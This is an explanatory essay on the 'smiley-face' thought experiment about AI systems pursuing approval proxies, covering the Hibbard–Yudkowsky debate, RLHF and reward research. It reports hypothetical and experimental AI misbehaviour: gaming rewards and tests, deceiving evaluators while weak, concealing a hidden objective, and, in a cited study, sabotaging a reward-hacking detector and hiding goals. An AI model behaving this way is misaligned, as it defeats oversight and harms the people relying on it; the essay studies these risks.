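# AI systems that turn large resources into proxies for human approval

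## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

The smiley-face scenario is a thought experiment in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do harm and how to prevent it. In the scenario, builders want a machine to make people happy but can only give it a measurable sign of happiness to go by. The question is whether the machine, once powerful enough, would fill the universe with that sign and leave people with nothing.

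The scenario grew out of *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 column by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon after. He did not trust laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, which forbid a robot to injure a human being and require it to obey orders. Hibbard argued that laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, so a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes, as a lawyer would.

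Hibbard's alternative was to build in a motive. Learning needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and he wanted designers to choose those values. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to forecast people's future happiness and use the forecasts to guide their actions.

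Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If a superintelligence were motivated by that network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Yudkowsky called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers expected. Hibbard had seen a draft, and in his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he argued that it was contradictory to suppose a machine could be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

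### How ratings become a training signal

A system's *objective* is the standard it actually uses to rank outcomes or actions, which may differ from what its designers intended. An *optimiser* is a system that searches possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on some objective. A *maximiser* is an optimiser that always takes the highest-scoring option it can find, however extreme.

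Yudkowsky, in Bostrom and Cirkovic, gives the example of a programmer who wants a chess program to play better than she does. If she wrote in the moves herself, it would play only as well as she does, so she has to write a search for winning moves. She then can't predict the program's next move, though she can still predict that it will win. Other strong optimisers are also easier to predict by their goal than by their individual actions, which is why so much of the scenario depends on what the objective is.

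A *proxy* is something measurable that a system pursues in place of what its designers want. No instrument measures human approval directly, but a program can take in an *approval proxy*, such as a smile on a camera, a rating, or a number that another program computes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions of a prompt x and an answer y to distinguish the goal from the proxy. r⋆(x, y) represents what the developers want, which nobody observes, and r̃(x, y) is the score that training uses. The proxy is faulty if the two functions would rank answers differently. Such a fault can go unnoticed until the score becomes a target, when it tends to stop tracking what it measured (Goodhart's law).

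Developers now train chatbots in a way that closely resembles Hibbard's plan. The method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trains a system to score well on human ratings or on a model fitted to them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), Christiano and colleagues pioneered it in 2017 on Atari games and robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up in 2022 to large language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot.

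The process begins with a language model that can already write. It produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a number meant to predict how people would judge it. The formula that connects the numbers to the choices, as it stands in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is

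P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂. On the right, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% if y₁ scores one point higher and about 95% if it scores three points higher. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own, and the formula sets no maximum score.

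Once developers have the reward model, nobody needs to read each new answer. The language model writes, the reward model scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang and colleagues give the quantity that this adjustment maximises, which in slightly simplified notation is

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score. In the second, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and D measures how far π's behaviour has moved from π₀'s. β sets how heavily that movement counts against the score. Developers also use signals that don't require a human choice for each score, such as verdicts from AI judges or results from automatic checkers for mathematics and code.

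So people's judgement reaches the chatbot indirectly, through what the 2025 survey calls a "proxy for human preference". This only partly resembles Hibbard's plan. His recogniser was to watch people and to stay inside the finished machine as its motive. A reward model for a chatbot scores pieces of text, and developers use the score to adjust another model. This procedure doesn't determine whether that other model ends up with the score as its own objective.

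### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky put the scenario as a question. To get from a machine trained on signs of happiness to a galaxy of smiley faces, five things have to be true:

1. Training leaves the system with an approval proxy as its objective.
2. Some artefact scores better on the proxy, for its cost, than real human approval does.
3. More matter and energy keep raising the score.
4. The system plans over outcomes and is able to get those resources.
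5. The objective gives no weight to what the artefacts displace.

If all five conditions hold and the system is a maximiser, it turns as much matter and energy as it can get into *proxy artefacts*, which are objects or states of affairs it brings about because they score well, whether or not anyone approves of them. People lose whatever they needed those resources for.

Suppose a system gets one point for every smile that its recogniser accepts, and has 1,000 units of resources to use. A sincere smile takes one unit, because the system has to do somebody a real favour to get it. A molecular smiley face, which the recogniser also accepts, takes a thousandth of a unit. The system could therefore earn 1,000 points by using all its resources on favours, or a million by using them on smiley faces. Since it ranks outcomes only by the number of accepted smiles (premise 1), it makes smiley faces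 (premise 2). With twice the resources it could make twice as many (premise 3), so it acquires more resources (premise 4), and it has no reason to spare the ones that people live on (premise 5).

### Dropping one premise at a time

If premise 1 is false, the system has some other objective and the rest of the argument does not apply to it. The premise excludes systems that value people's happiness itself, which is what designers hope for, and systems whose objectives have no connection to approval. For example, suppose people rated a chatbot's answers highly because they were accurate, and training left it with accuracy as its objective. Although the ratings shaped it, it would rank outcomes by whether questions get correct answers, and would have no use for smiley faces however powerful it became. It might still use a galaxy's resources in ways people would not want, but that would be a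 different scenario and would need its own argument. In Hibbard's plan, premise 1 is true by design because the designers install the recogniser as the motive, whereas for RLHF it is a claim about what training produces.

Premise 2 rules out any proxy for which pleasing people earns the most points per unit of resources. In the earlier example with 1,000 units, if a counterfeit smile took ten units and a sincere one still took one, faking would earn 100 points and helping would earn 1,000, so the system would help. Its objective would still be the number of smiles, with no added concern for people.

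The proxy could be something other than a smiley face. In a later blog post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had a recogniser that accepts exactly the human expressions Hibbard himself would call smiles. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the superintelligence then wires a human face into a permanent smile and makes copies. A stricter recogniser rules out some proxies, but premise 2 fails only if no remaining proxy satisfies the recogniser more efficiently than genuine human approval does.

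Even a system that prefers counterfeits might need very few of them. Premise 3 excludes a *satiable objective*, one with a reachable top score beyond which further resources add little or nothing. Suppose the score is 1 if a particular programmer appears to smile today and 0 if she does not, and the system is certain of the result. A single forged smile then achieves the top score, so the proxy fails completely but the damage is limited to one forgery. A commenter on *Magical Categories* instead had in mind a score that is linear in smiles, so that the billionth smile adds as much as the first. The commenter noted that, on such a score, the smiles a system could earn by pleasing its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could produce in even a short time with the means to copy faces.

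Premise 4 has two parts, planning over outcomes and the ability to take resources. A system plans over outcomes if it compares the states of the world its actions would lead to. A program that picks each reply only for its immediate score may flatter its users without ever seeking raw materials. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources, helps explain why a planner would want more matter and energy, but not how it would be able to take them.

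Yudkowsky's own account includes a case in which the system lacks that power. He wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic that a young system may be able to produce what its recogniser accepts only by doing the tasks people set it. Its programmers are cleverer than it is and can change its code without its consent, and it behaves as they hoped. Once it is more intelligent than any human and has its own nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), it can start tiling the galaxy with what its recogniser accepts. Its objective has not changed. Nobody watching the young system could tell from its helpfulness alone whether it valued people or only their smiles. The commenter under *Magical Categories* went further, arguing that a system that understood its own prospects would behave well early on mainly to deceive its programmers, because their smiles were worth so little to it.

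Premise 5 is that the objective does not value human lives, or anything else the artefacts would displace, enough to stop the process. In the 2001 column, Hibbard suggested that machines should also value measures of people's quality of life, such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children. An objective could rank every outcome in which someone is harmed below every outcome in which nobody is, and count smiles only to choose among outcomes that are equal in that respect. A system with that objective might still cover dead planets with smiley faces, but it would leave the Earth alone, and the people whose approval the designers wanted would be no worse off.

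Giving people a smaller weight in the objective might not help. In his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky told Hibbard that people's frowns would be "outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces". If each of eight billion frowning people takes off one point and each smiley face adds one, the total becomes positive once the system has made eight billion and one smiley faces. Premise 5 therefore has to cover objectives that give people some weight, if enough artefacts can outweigh it.

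At least two of the premises are not independent. The nanotechnology that would let a system gather matter on a large scale (premise 4) would also make artefacts easy to produce (premise 2), so a single change in the system's abilities could make both true. Giving each of the five premises an 80% chance and multiplying them gives about 33%, but that result is right only if all five are independent.

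## Would a system that intelligent not know what people meant?

Hibbard claimed that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy could tell a smiley from a face. If he was right, premises 1 and 4 can't both be true, because any machine able to take a galaxy's resources would understand happiness too well to have a smiley-face objective.

Hibbard made the engineering case in an email to Yudkowsky on 5 June 2006, after reading the draft chapter. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, engineers could also build a recogniser of faces, voices and body language more accurate than any living person, and it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. Two days later he asked whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, or that it can but the result won't be friendly. Hibbard thought the smiley-face example supported neither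 claim, because it assumed that a brilliant machine would have an absurdly bad recogniser.

Yudkowsky replied that researchers tend to judge a machine to be more stupid the further its behavior is from what they want. A machine that accepts smiley faces seems foolish compared with the programmers' idea of a smile, but the machine doesn't have that idea. It also doesn't inspect its own program and hand it back if the program does the wrong thing, because, as he wrote, "The AI *is* the code".

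### Two rules that fit the same examples

Yudkowsky agreed, in an email of 12 June, that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. A trivial program could too, by comparing the ones and zeros that make up the two images. But whether a machine classifies either image as a smile depends on the rule it has learned, because the image alone doesn't determine what counts as one.

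His example has two sets of data. Dataset 1, the training data, contains three human smiles labelled "plus" and twelve other things labelled "minus": six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car. Dataset 2 is what the machine meets after it has become a superintelligence. It has eighteen items, including two new human smiles, three smileys, three galaxies and two nanofactories. Yudkowsky gave two ways of sorting Dataset 2 without spelling out the rules behind them, but the following two rules would produce them:

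| | Human smiles | Dogs, cats, boats, cars | Galaxies, nanofactories | Smileys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in Dataset 1? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rule A: a smiling human face | Plus | Minus | Minus | Plus only if human, so minus |
| Rule B: anything with the shape of a smile | Plus | Minus | Minus | Plus |

Both rules get all fifteen training examples right. On the eighteen items in Dataset 2, they disagree only about the three smileys. Rule A accepts two items, and Rule B accepts those two plus the smileys. More computing power doesn't help to choose between the rules, because both would still fit the same fifteen examples. The designers want Rule A, but that preference isn't in the data.

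The rule "any human face" also fits Dataset 1, because the dataset contains no unhappy people. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replaced the dogs with frowns, which eliminates that rule but not Rule B. A designer could also include smileys labelled "minus", and Hibbard was right that even a simple neural network can learn that distinction. But the new examples eliminate only the rules that contradict them. The next difficult case might be a realistic miniature sculpture of a face, and designers would have to think of each such case before the machine found it.

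*Magical Categories* also shows how many rules there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each could be a plus or a minus, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them all. Each labelled image halves the number of sortings that remain, but no realistic number of labels brings it down to one. In practice, the learner settles on a rule because of its *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some rules over others that fit equally well.

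This count can't show that a machine would choose badly. People face the same number of possible rules and still learn what a smile is from a few examples. Hibbard relied on that fact in his 15 June reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that humans agree very widely about how to classify things and would not understand one another otherwise. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as they do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". People would disagree about some borderline cases, but a molecular smiley face isn't one of them.

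Hibbard's consensus is real, but Yudkowsky later argued in *Magical Categories* that people reject the molecular smiley so quickly because they know what the classification is for. Someone sorting artworks would happily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone deciding what a superintelligence should produce would not want it to produce paintings of her. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose, so a machine has to learn the purpose as well as the word. A set of labelled photographs may carry very little information about that purpose.

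### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed all the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

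The tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that it "might or might not be fact" and that he had never found an original source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The 1992 version, quoted in the blog post *Detecting Tanks*, already calls the story a "legend". The details also differ between versions. In one, the network learned the angle of the shadows, because the tanks were photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch. In another, told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, somebody had developed two rolls of film differently.

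Gwern traces the tank story to a question about early neural-network research that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was speculating about what might have gone wrong, and the researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. Gwern accepts that networks sometimes learn an accidental feature of their training data, but thinks the story exaggerates the danger and recommends using real cases instead.

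The two-dataset argument doesn't depend on the story, because it is logically possible for two rules to agree on one set of examples and disagree on another. The story seemed to add evidence that a learner given ordinary data will pick the wrong rule, but without a real case behind it, it provides none.

### Asking people to confirm

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a design Hibbard had given up. By 2006 he had rejected the idea of a fixed recogniser, and he quoted to Yudkowsky a 2004 conference paper in which he had proposed a replacement with two layers of learning. The first layer learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first layer defines it. Both keep learning indefinitely, so that people can correct the machine's idea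 of happiness if it is wrong or if the world changes.

This improves on the 2001 plan, in which correction stops once the recogniser is installed. But Yudkowsky saw the same weakness here, because the first layer also depends on something the machine observes. Molecular speakers "chirping 'Yes! Good job!'" could supply the agreement. In *Magical Categories* he imagined the machine copying things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

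Only agreement from recognised humans counts in Hibbard's design, so the machine would have to mistake the speakers for humans. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that people are almost unanimous about what a human is, and a machine that shared their understanding would not make that mistake. However, the first layer also determines who counts as human, so an error there would let the speakers confirm the machine's other errors. Even if the machine recognised humans perfectly, making real people say yes might still be easier than making them happy.

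Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It averages happiness, or combines it in another way that gives no reason to change the number of people, and it gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It also models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not work through it. That leaves a gap in his case, since the rule about the dead directly targets premise 5. But requiring accurate recognition assumes the point in dispute. Yudkowsky said that "recognize as accurately as any human" should read "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed that this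 wording was better.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about similar questions in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote that an objective based on happiness in faces, voices and body language "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", or by a drug he called "euphoride". Hibbard answered that a machine that pursued such things would be a mere loop of stimulus and response. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That model would associate happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction.

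Hibbard compared this to how a baby at first values its mother for warmth, milk and smiles and later values her in much richer ways. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example shows that a simple signal can grow into a concern for the person behind it. But a machine could also build the rich model Hibbard describes and use it only to predict which actions will produce smiles. It would know that people want friends and freedom, and would provide them for as long as that was the easiest way to get a smile. Hibbard's own account of reinforcement learning allows for this, since his *Reply to AIRisk* calls it a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, an AI can use excellent means to serve a silly motive, and the alleged contradiction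 disappears.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came close to this position in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that happy faces were too shallow a goal, and with Hibbard that a superintelligent machine must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions. Such a machine would not mistake happy faces for happy people. "It's not that stupid", he wrote. But he thought it could still fill the world with happy faces if they were its goal.

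Yudkowsky replied that even deep abstractions don't determine how to classify something. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and none of these is the one correct way to group it. He then used Legg's point against Hibbard. If the machine can tell smiles from happiness, and its designers have rewarded it for smiles, it will keep pursuing smiles. On this view, greater intelligence helps the machine distinguish the proxy from what the designers wanted, but gives it no reason to pursue what they wanted instead.

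The best-known version of this answer is *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger argues that a superintelligence may well understand its programmers' values but will still act on the objective they wrote when they understood those values imperfectly. Telling the first version to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to write that instruction in code too, and "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean" (quoted in Matthew Barnett, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023).

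One commenter on *Magical Categories* objected that this assumes a fixed objective. The commenter argued that if the machine's moral sense can change as it learns, it should improve along with everything else. Another replied that a machine free to revise its objective could satisfy it most easily by replacing it with something trivial, such as a counter that keeps going up. Neither outcome follows from intelligence alone, because the result depends on the part of the machine that judges the revisions.

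### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a different objection, which he said needed no assumptions about human values. He described a machine that plans to put a smiley face on every molecule but has code that makes it check with its programmers first. The programmers say no, so the machine should drop the plan. Defenders of the scenario then suppose it rewires the programmers' brains so they say yes. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would not check before the rewiring.

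This objection works against that particular story. A commenter tried to repair the story by having the machine ask permission for something that sounds harmless, such as building nanomachines to increase happiness. It then uses the nanomachines to take control of the programmers. The machine has asked permission, at least formally, so whether it has broken the rule depends on whether the rule requires it to describe the whole plan honestly, and on whether it is trying to learn what the programmers think or only to get a yes.

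Loosemore argued more generally that the machine is logically inconsistent, because it knows it can make reasoning errors and has overwhelming evidence that its plan results from one, yet it carries on. The commenter answered that if the plan really does maximise "smileyness" as the machine defines it, the machine has made no reasoning error, even if the programmers made a terrible mistake in choosing the definition.

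Both can be right, but about different machines. Suppose a machine's objective is to do what its programmers meant, and its current best guess is that they meant it to produce smiles. When the programmers protest, it learns that the guess is wrong, and ignoring them would be incoherent in the way Loosemore describes. If its objective is instead the number of smiles, it learns something about the programmers from the same protest, but nothing about whether smiles are worth making. Loosemore's argument is therefore a good reason to build the first kind of machine, but it doesn't show that a very intelligent machine must be of that kind.

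### What language models changed

Large language models can discuss what people mean by happiness, which no machine could do for most of this debate. Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) is easier than they had thought. His evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their literal words allowed something else.

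Barnett said that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. His argument concerned the *value identification problem*, which is to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones and that people can consult. A system that understood values perfectly might not help with this, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, and Barnett thought their quality was approaching that of an average person's. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that specifying them had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

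Barnett had some good evidence about what MIRI had expected. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. *Magical Categories* also fits Barnett's reading, because Yudkowsky wrote there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good".

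Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger maintained that the argument had always been about getting an AI to care. In a remark that Barnett quotes, Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". The older texts support this. MIRI's 2017 research agenda said that a system able to work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them. In *Magical Categories*, the machine with a perfect concept of a human smile still ends up wiring a face into a permanent smile.

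The record contains both worries, and Barnett thought that current arguments mattered more than who had been right ten years earlier. The expected order of events has changed most. In 2010 Yudkowsky welcomed another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, a machine able to explain human values would arrive too late for anyone to use its explanations safely. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted language ability like GPT-4's so early, and called it an update to some of their models.

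In the smiley-face scenario, the new order means designers no longer have to start with a crude smile detector. They could use a language model as the recogniser, and it would probably reject molecular smiley faces. This weakens the case for premise 1 in its original form, where the proxy is a picture-sorting rule learned from a few labelled faces. The language model's verdict is still a proxy for approval, though, and some of the replies to Barnett concerned what would happen if a powerful system searched for ways to get a good verdict. One commenter argued that the harder a system optimises an objective, the more exact the objective has to be, so a function about as good as human judgement might work for today's systems but fail for a much stronger one.

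Another commenter thought that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what people would want after ideal reflection with all the facts. Nobody can find out the latter by asking GPT-4. It may matter for planning a good long-term future, but avoiding the smiley faces requires much less. Anyone you asked would reject a galaxy full of them, and so would a language model that answered as people do.

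The argument continued in the winter of 2024–25, when LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of it, reviewed its posts from 2023. Barnett regretted his loose wording but kept his conclusion. He wrote that language models usually follow instructions as the user means them, so the old picture of a machine rigidly pursuing a badly written goal did not fit them. One reviewer agreed that opinion in the field had generally changed since 2007, when people thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values and that it would kill everyone first. The same reviewer criticised Yudkowsky for adding a disclaimer to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay about a genie, saying that it was not a parable about AI. The reviewer found this implausible.

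In a later discussion under *Magical Categories*, a commenter put Yudkowsky's example of the tiny molecular smiley to a language model and reported that it gave the right answer. Another commenter objected that if training had left the model wanting high scores from human raters, it would give the same answer, because raters would reward it. The correct reply is good evidence that the model knows what people mean by a smile, but poor evidence about whether it cares about people or only about its score. A third participant pointed out that the objection assumes training produces systems that pursue their scores at all, which some researchers dispute.

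## Would training give a system the proxy as its goal?

A chatbot's remarks about smiley faces are poor evidence of whether it cares about people or only about its score, so testing premise 1 means looking at how scoring changes a system during training.

### What a reward does in training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After each scored answer, the training algorithm changes the weights, making that answer more likely if it scored better than usual and less likely if it scored worse. In the simplest algorithm of this kind, the change is

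Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

θ is the network's weights and Δθ is the change in them. π(y | x) is the probability that the network gives answer y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of a change in the weights that raises this probability. α sets the step size, r is the score, and b is a baseline, such as the average score.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight z. It tells a joke with probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula, and otherwise gives a compliment. At z = 0, each has a 50% chance. If it tells a joke that scores one point above the baseline and α is 1, z rises to 0.5 and the chance of a joke rises to about 62%. A second such joke brings it to about 71%.

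The score appears in the formula only as a multiplier. The training program uses it to change the weights after the network has answered, and the network needn't receive the score or represent it in any way. After training, developers can switch off the reward model and the network will still produce jokes.

The formula also doesn't depend on why the network told the joke. The network might have been joking out of habit, trying to amuse people or trying to score well. Any of these could produce the same joke and earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

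### Four possible results

A chatbot trained on people's ratings could end up with at least four kinds of objective, which would come apart when a false answer would please the raters more than a true one:

| What the system wants | Does it give the pleasing false answer? | Is premise 1 true? |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Yes | Yes |
| What the ratings were meant to track, such as helpful and honest answers | No | No |
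| A mixture of drives that earned high ratings | It depends on which drives are strongest | Only if a drive for approval is strong enough to control what it does |
| Something people would not recognise | Nobody can say in advance | No |

In her influential 2022 essay *Without Specific Countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that training could produce systems that do whatever their evaluators will rate highly. She imagined a company training one system on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. The evaluators make mistakes and sometimes prefer an impressive result to an honest report of failure, so a system that understood them could outscore an honest one by deceiving them whenever they wouldn't notice. Cotra called this "playing the training game". If the evaluators catch and penalise a deception, the system may learn to be honest, but it may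 instead learn to deceive only when it won't be caught, which would get a higher score.

Cotra's argument is mainly about behaviour. A system might play the training game because it wants the score, or because a good score protects some other goal from being trained away. She thought both possibilities were dangerous, but premise 1 is true only of the system that wants the score.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a system trained with reward won't necessarily seek reward. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash at that moment, so the update strengthens whatever made it recognise the trash and pick it up. The update doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the action. If the robot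 later learns what the button does, it still has little reason to press it. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and a robot whose goal is to put away trash would predict that it would then put away less.

Turner disputed the common argument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, which in this example includes putting trash in the can. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't give them that aim.

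Turner limited his claim to algorithms like the one above, which adjust a network's behaviour directly. The online question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* cites Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems predict the reward from each possible action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Predicted reward is their objective by design, much as predicted happiness would have been for Hibbard's machines. A language model trained only by the formula above has no such built-in objective. But if developers have it write a hundred answers and show the user the one that the reward model scores highest, the language model and the reward model together search for a high score.

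### Rewarding an agent when it makes you smile

Turner also asked what would go wrong if you rewarded an agent whenever it made you smile. He expected the agent to develop a collection of tendencies tied to particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. Many different actions would have made you smile during training, and he saw no reason why the agent should learn from them a single overriding concern with smiles. He thought the common prediction that it would paralyse your face into a smile assumed far too much about what training produces.

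One commenter replied that this describes less intelligent systems, and that in more intelligent ones such tendencies would merge into large-scale goals, though the commenter doubted these would be as easy to describe as making people smile. Another had often repeated stories of this kind to show that nobody knew how to rule such an outcome out, so something similarly bad might happen, but had never meant them as predictions. That is a reasonable use of a thought experiment, but it gives no estimate of how likely premise 1 is.

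Turner's trash robot ends up wanting roughly what its trainer wanted, while the agent in the smile example has a mixture of goals. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a mixture might form in a language model. The model first learns to predict text, then training on instructions gives it a basic personality and some drives. A model that understands its task is more likely to complete it, so training strengthens a drive to understand tasks. The model also develops drives for effectiveness, knowledge and self-presentation, which means showing its results in the best light. The developers also train it to follow written principles, but most of the later training rewards success at difficult tasks, and perfect honesty doesn't always earn the highest score. The fictional system Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance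 AI research, and treats most other things as constraints.

Approval is only one of Agent-4's drives, but the story still ends with engineered creatures that approve of everything, because they satisfy some of those drives. A system with a weak drive for approval could therefore make some proxies for it if it had resources to spare, though its other aims would determine how it used most of those resources.

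In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect goals much further from what the trainers rewarded. One of their analogies is the human taste for sweet things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people came to like sweetness. Once they had the technology, they made sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares think training will leave AI systems with similarly indirect preferences, and that a powerful system will satisfy them in ways nobody predicted.

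On this view, a system trained on smiles would want something that had led to smiles in training, rather than a galaxy of smiley faces, and people might see no connection between that goal and smiles. Premise 1 would then be false, although people might lose just as much. The comparison with evolution has limits, however. Developers can deliberately test and retrain a system, which evolution could not do, and a language model already has many human concepts when it begins reinforcement learning.

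### A model built to please reward models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown that a language model can have an approval proxy as its objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if users would dislike it. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases, leaving the other five out of this stage. Finally, they trained it to conceal the objective.

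The model also acted on the five held-back biases. It had been trained on text saying that reward models score those behaviours highly, but no training step had rewarded it for them. An objective of getting high scores from reward models explains this, whereas 47 separately learned habits would give the model no reason to adopt five more. Anthropic later repeated the three stages on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and again concluded from tests of generalisation that the model had internalised the objective.

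This is close to what premise 1 describes, because the model combined what it knew about the scorer with a general tendency to please it. But the researchers chose that objective and designed the training to produce it. Their success shows that premise 1 can be true of a language model, but is little evidence of how often ordinary training would make it true.

### What a model learns from cheating

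A model that learns to cheat might also acquire a general aim of scoring well. Scoring well in ways that defeat the purpose of the training or test is called *reward hacking*. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on small shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that the model can then carry this strategy over to other tasks.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either invented documents or instructions in the prompt. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick was to make a program stop and report success before the tests could fail it.

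As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In about half its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that training had only given the model the goal of getting a high score. Sabotaging a detector could help the model keep cheating, but describing hostile goals earned it no reward.

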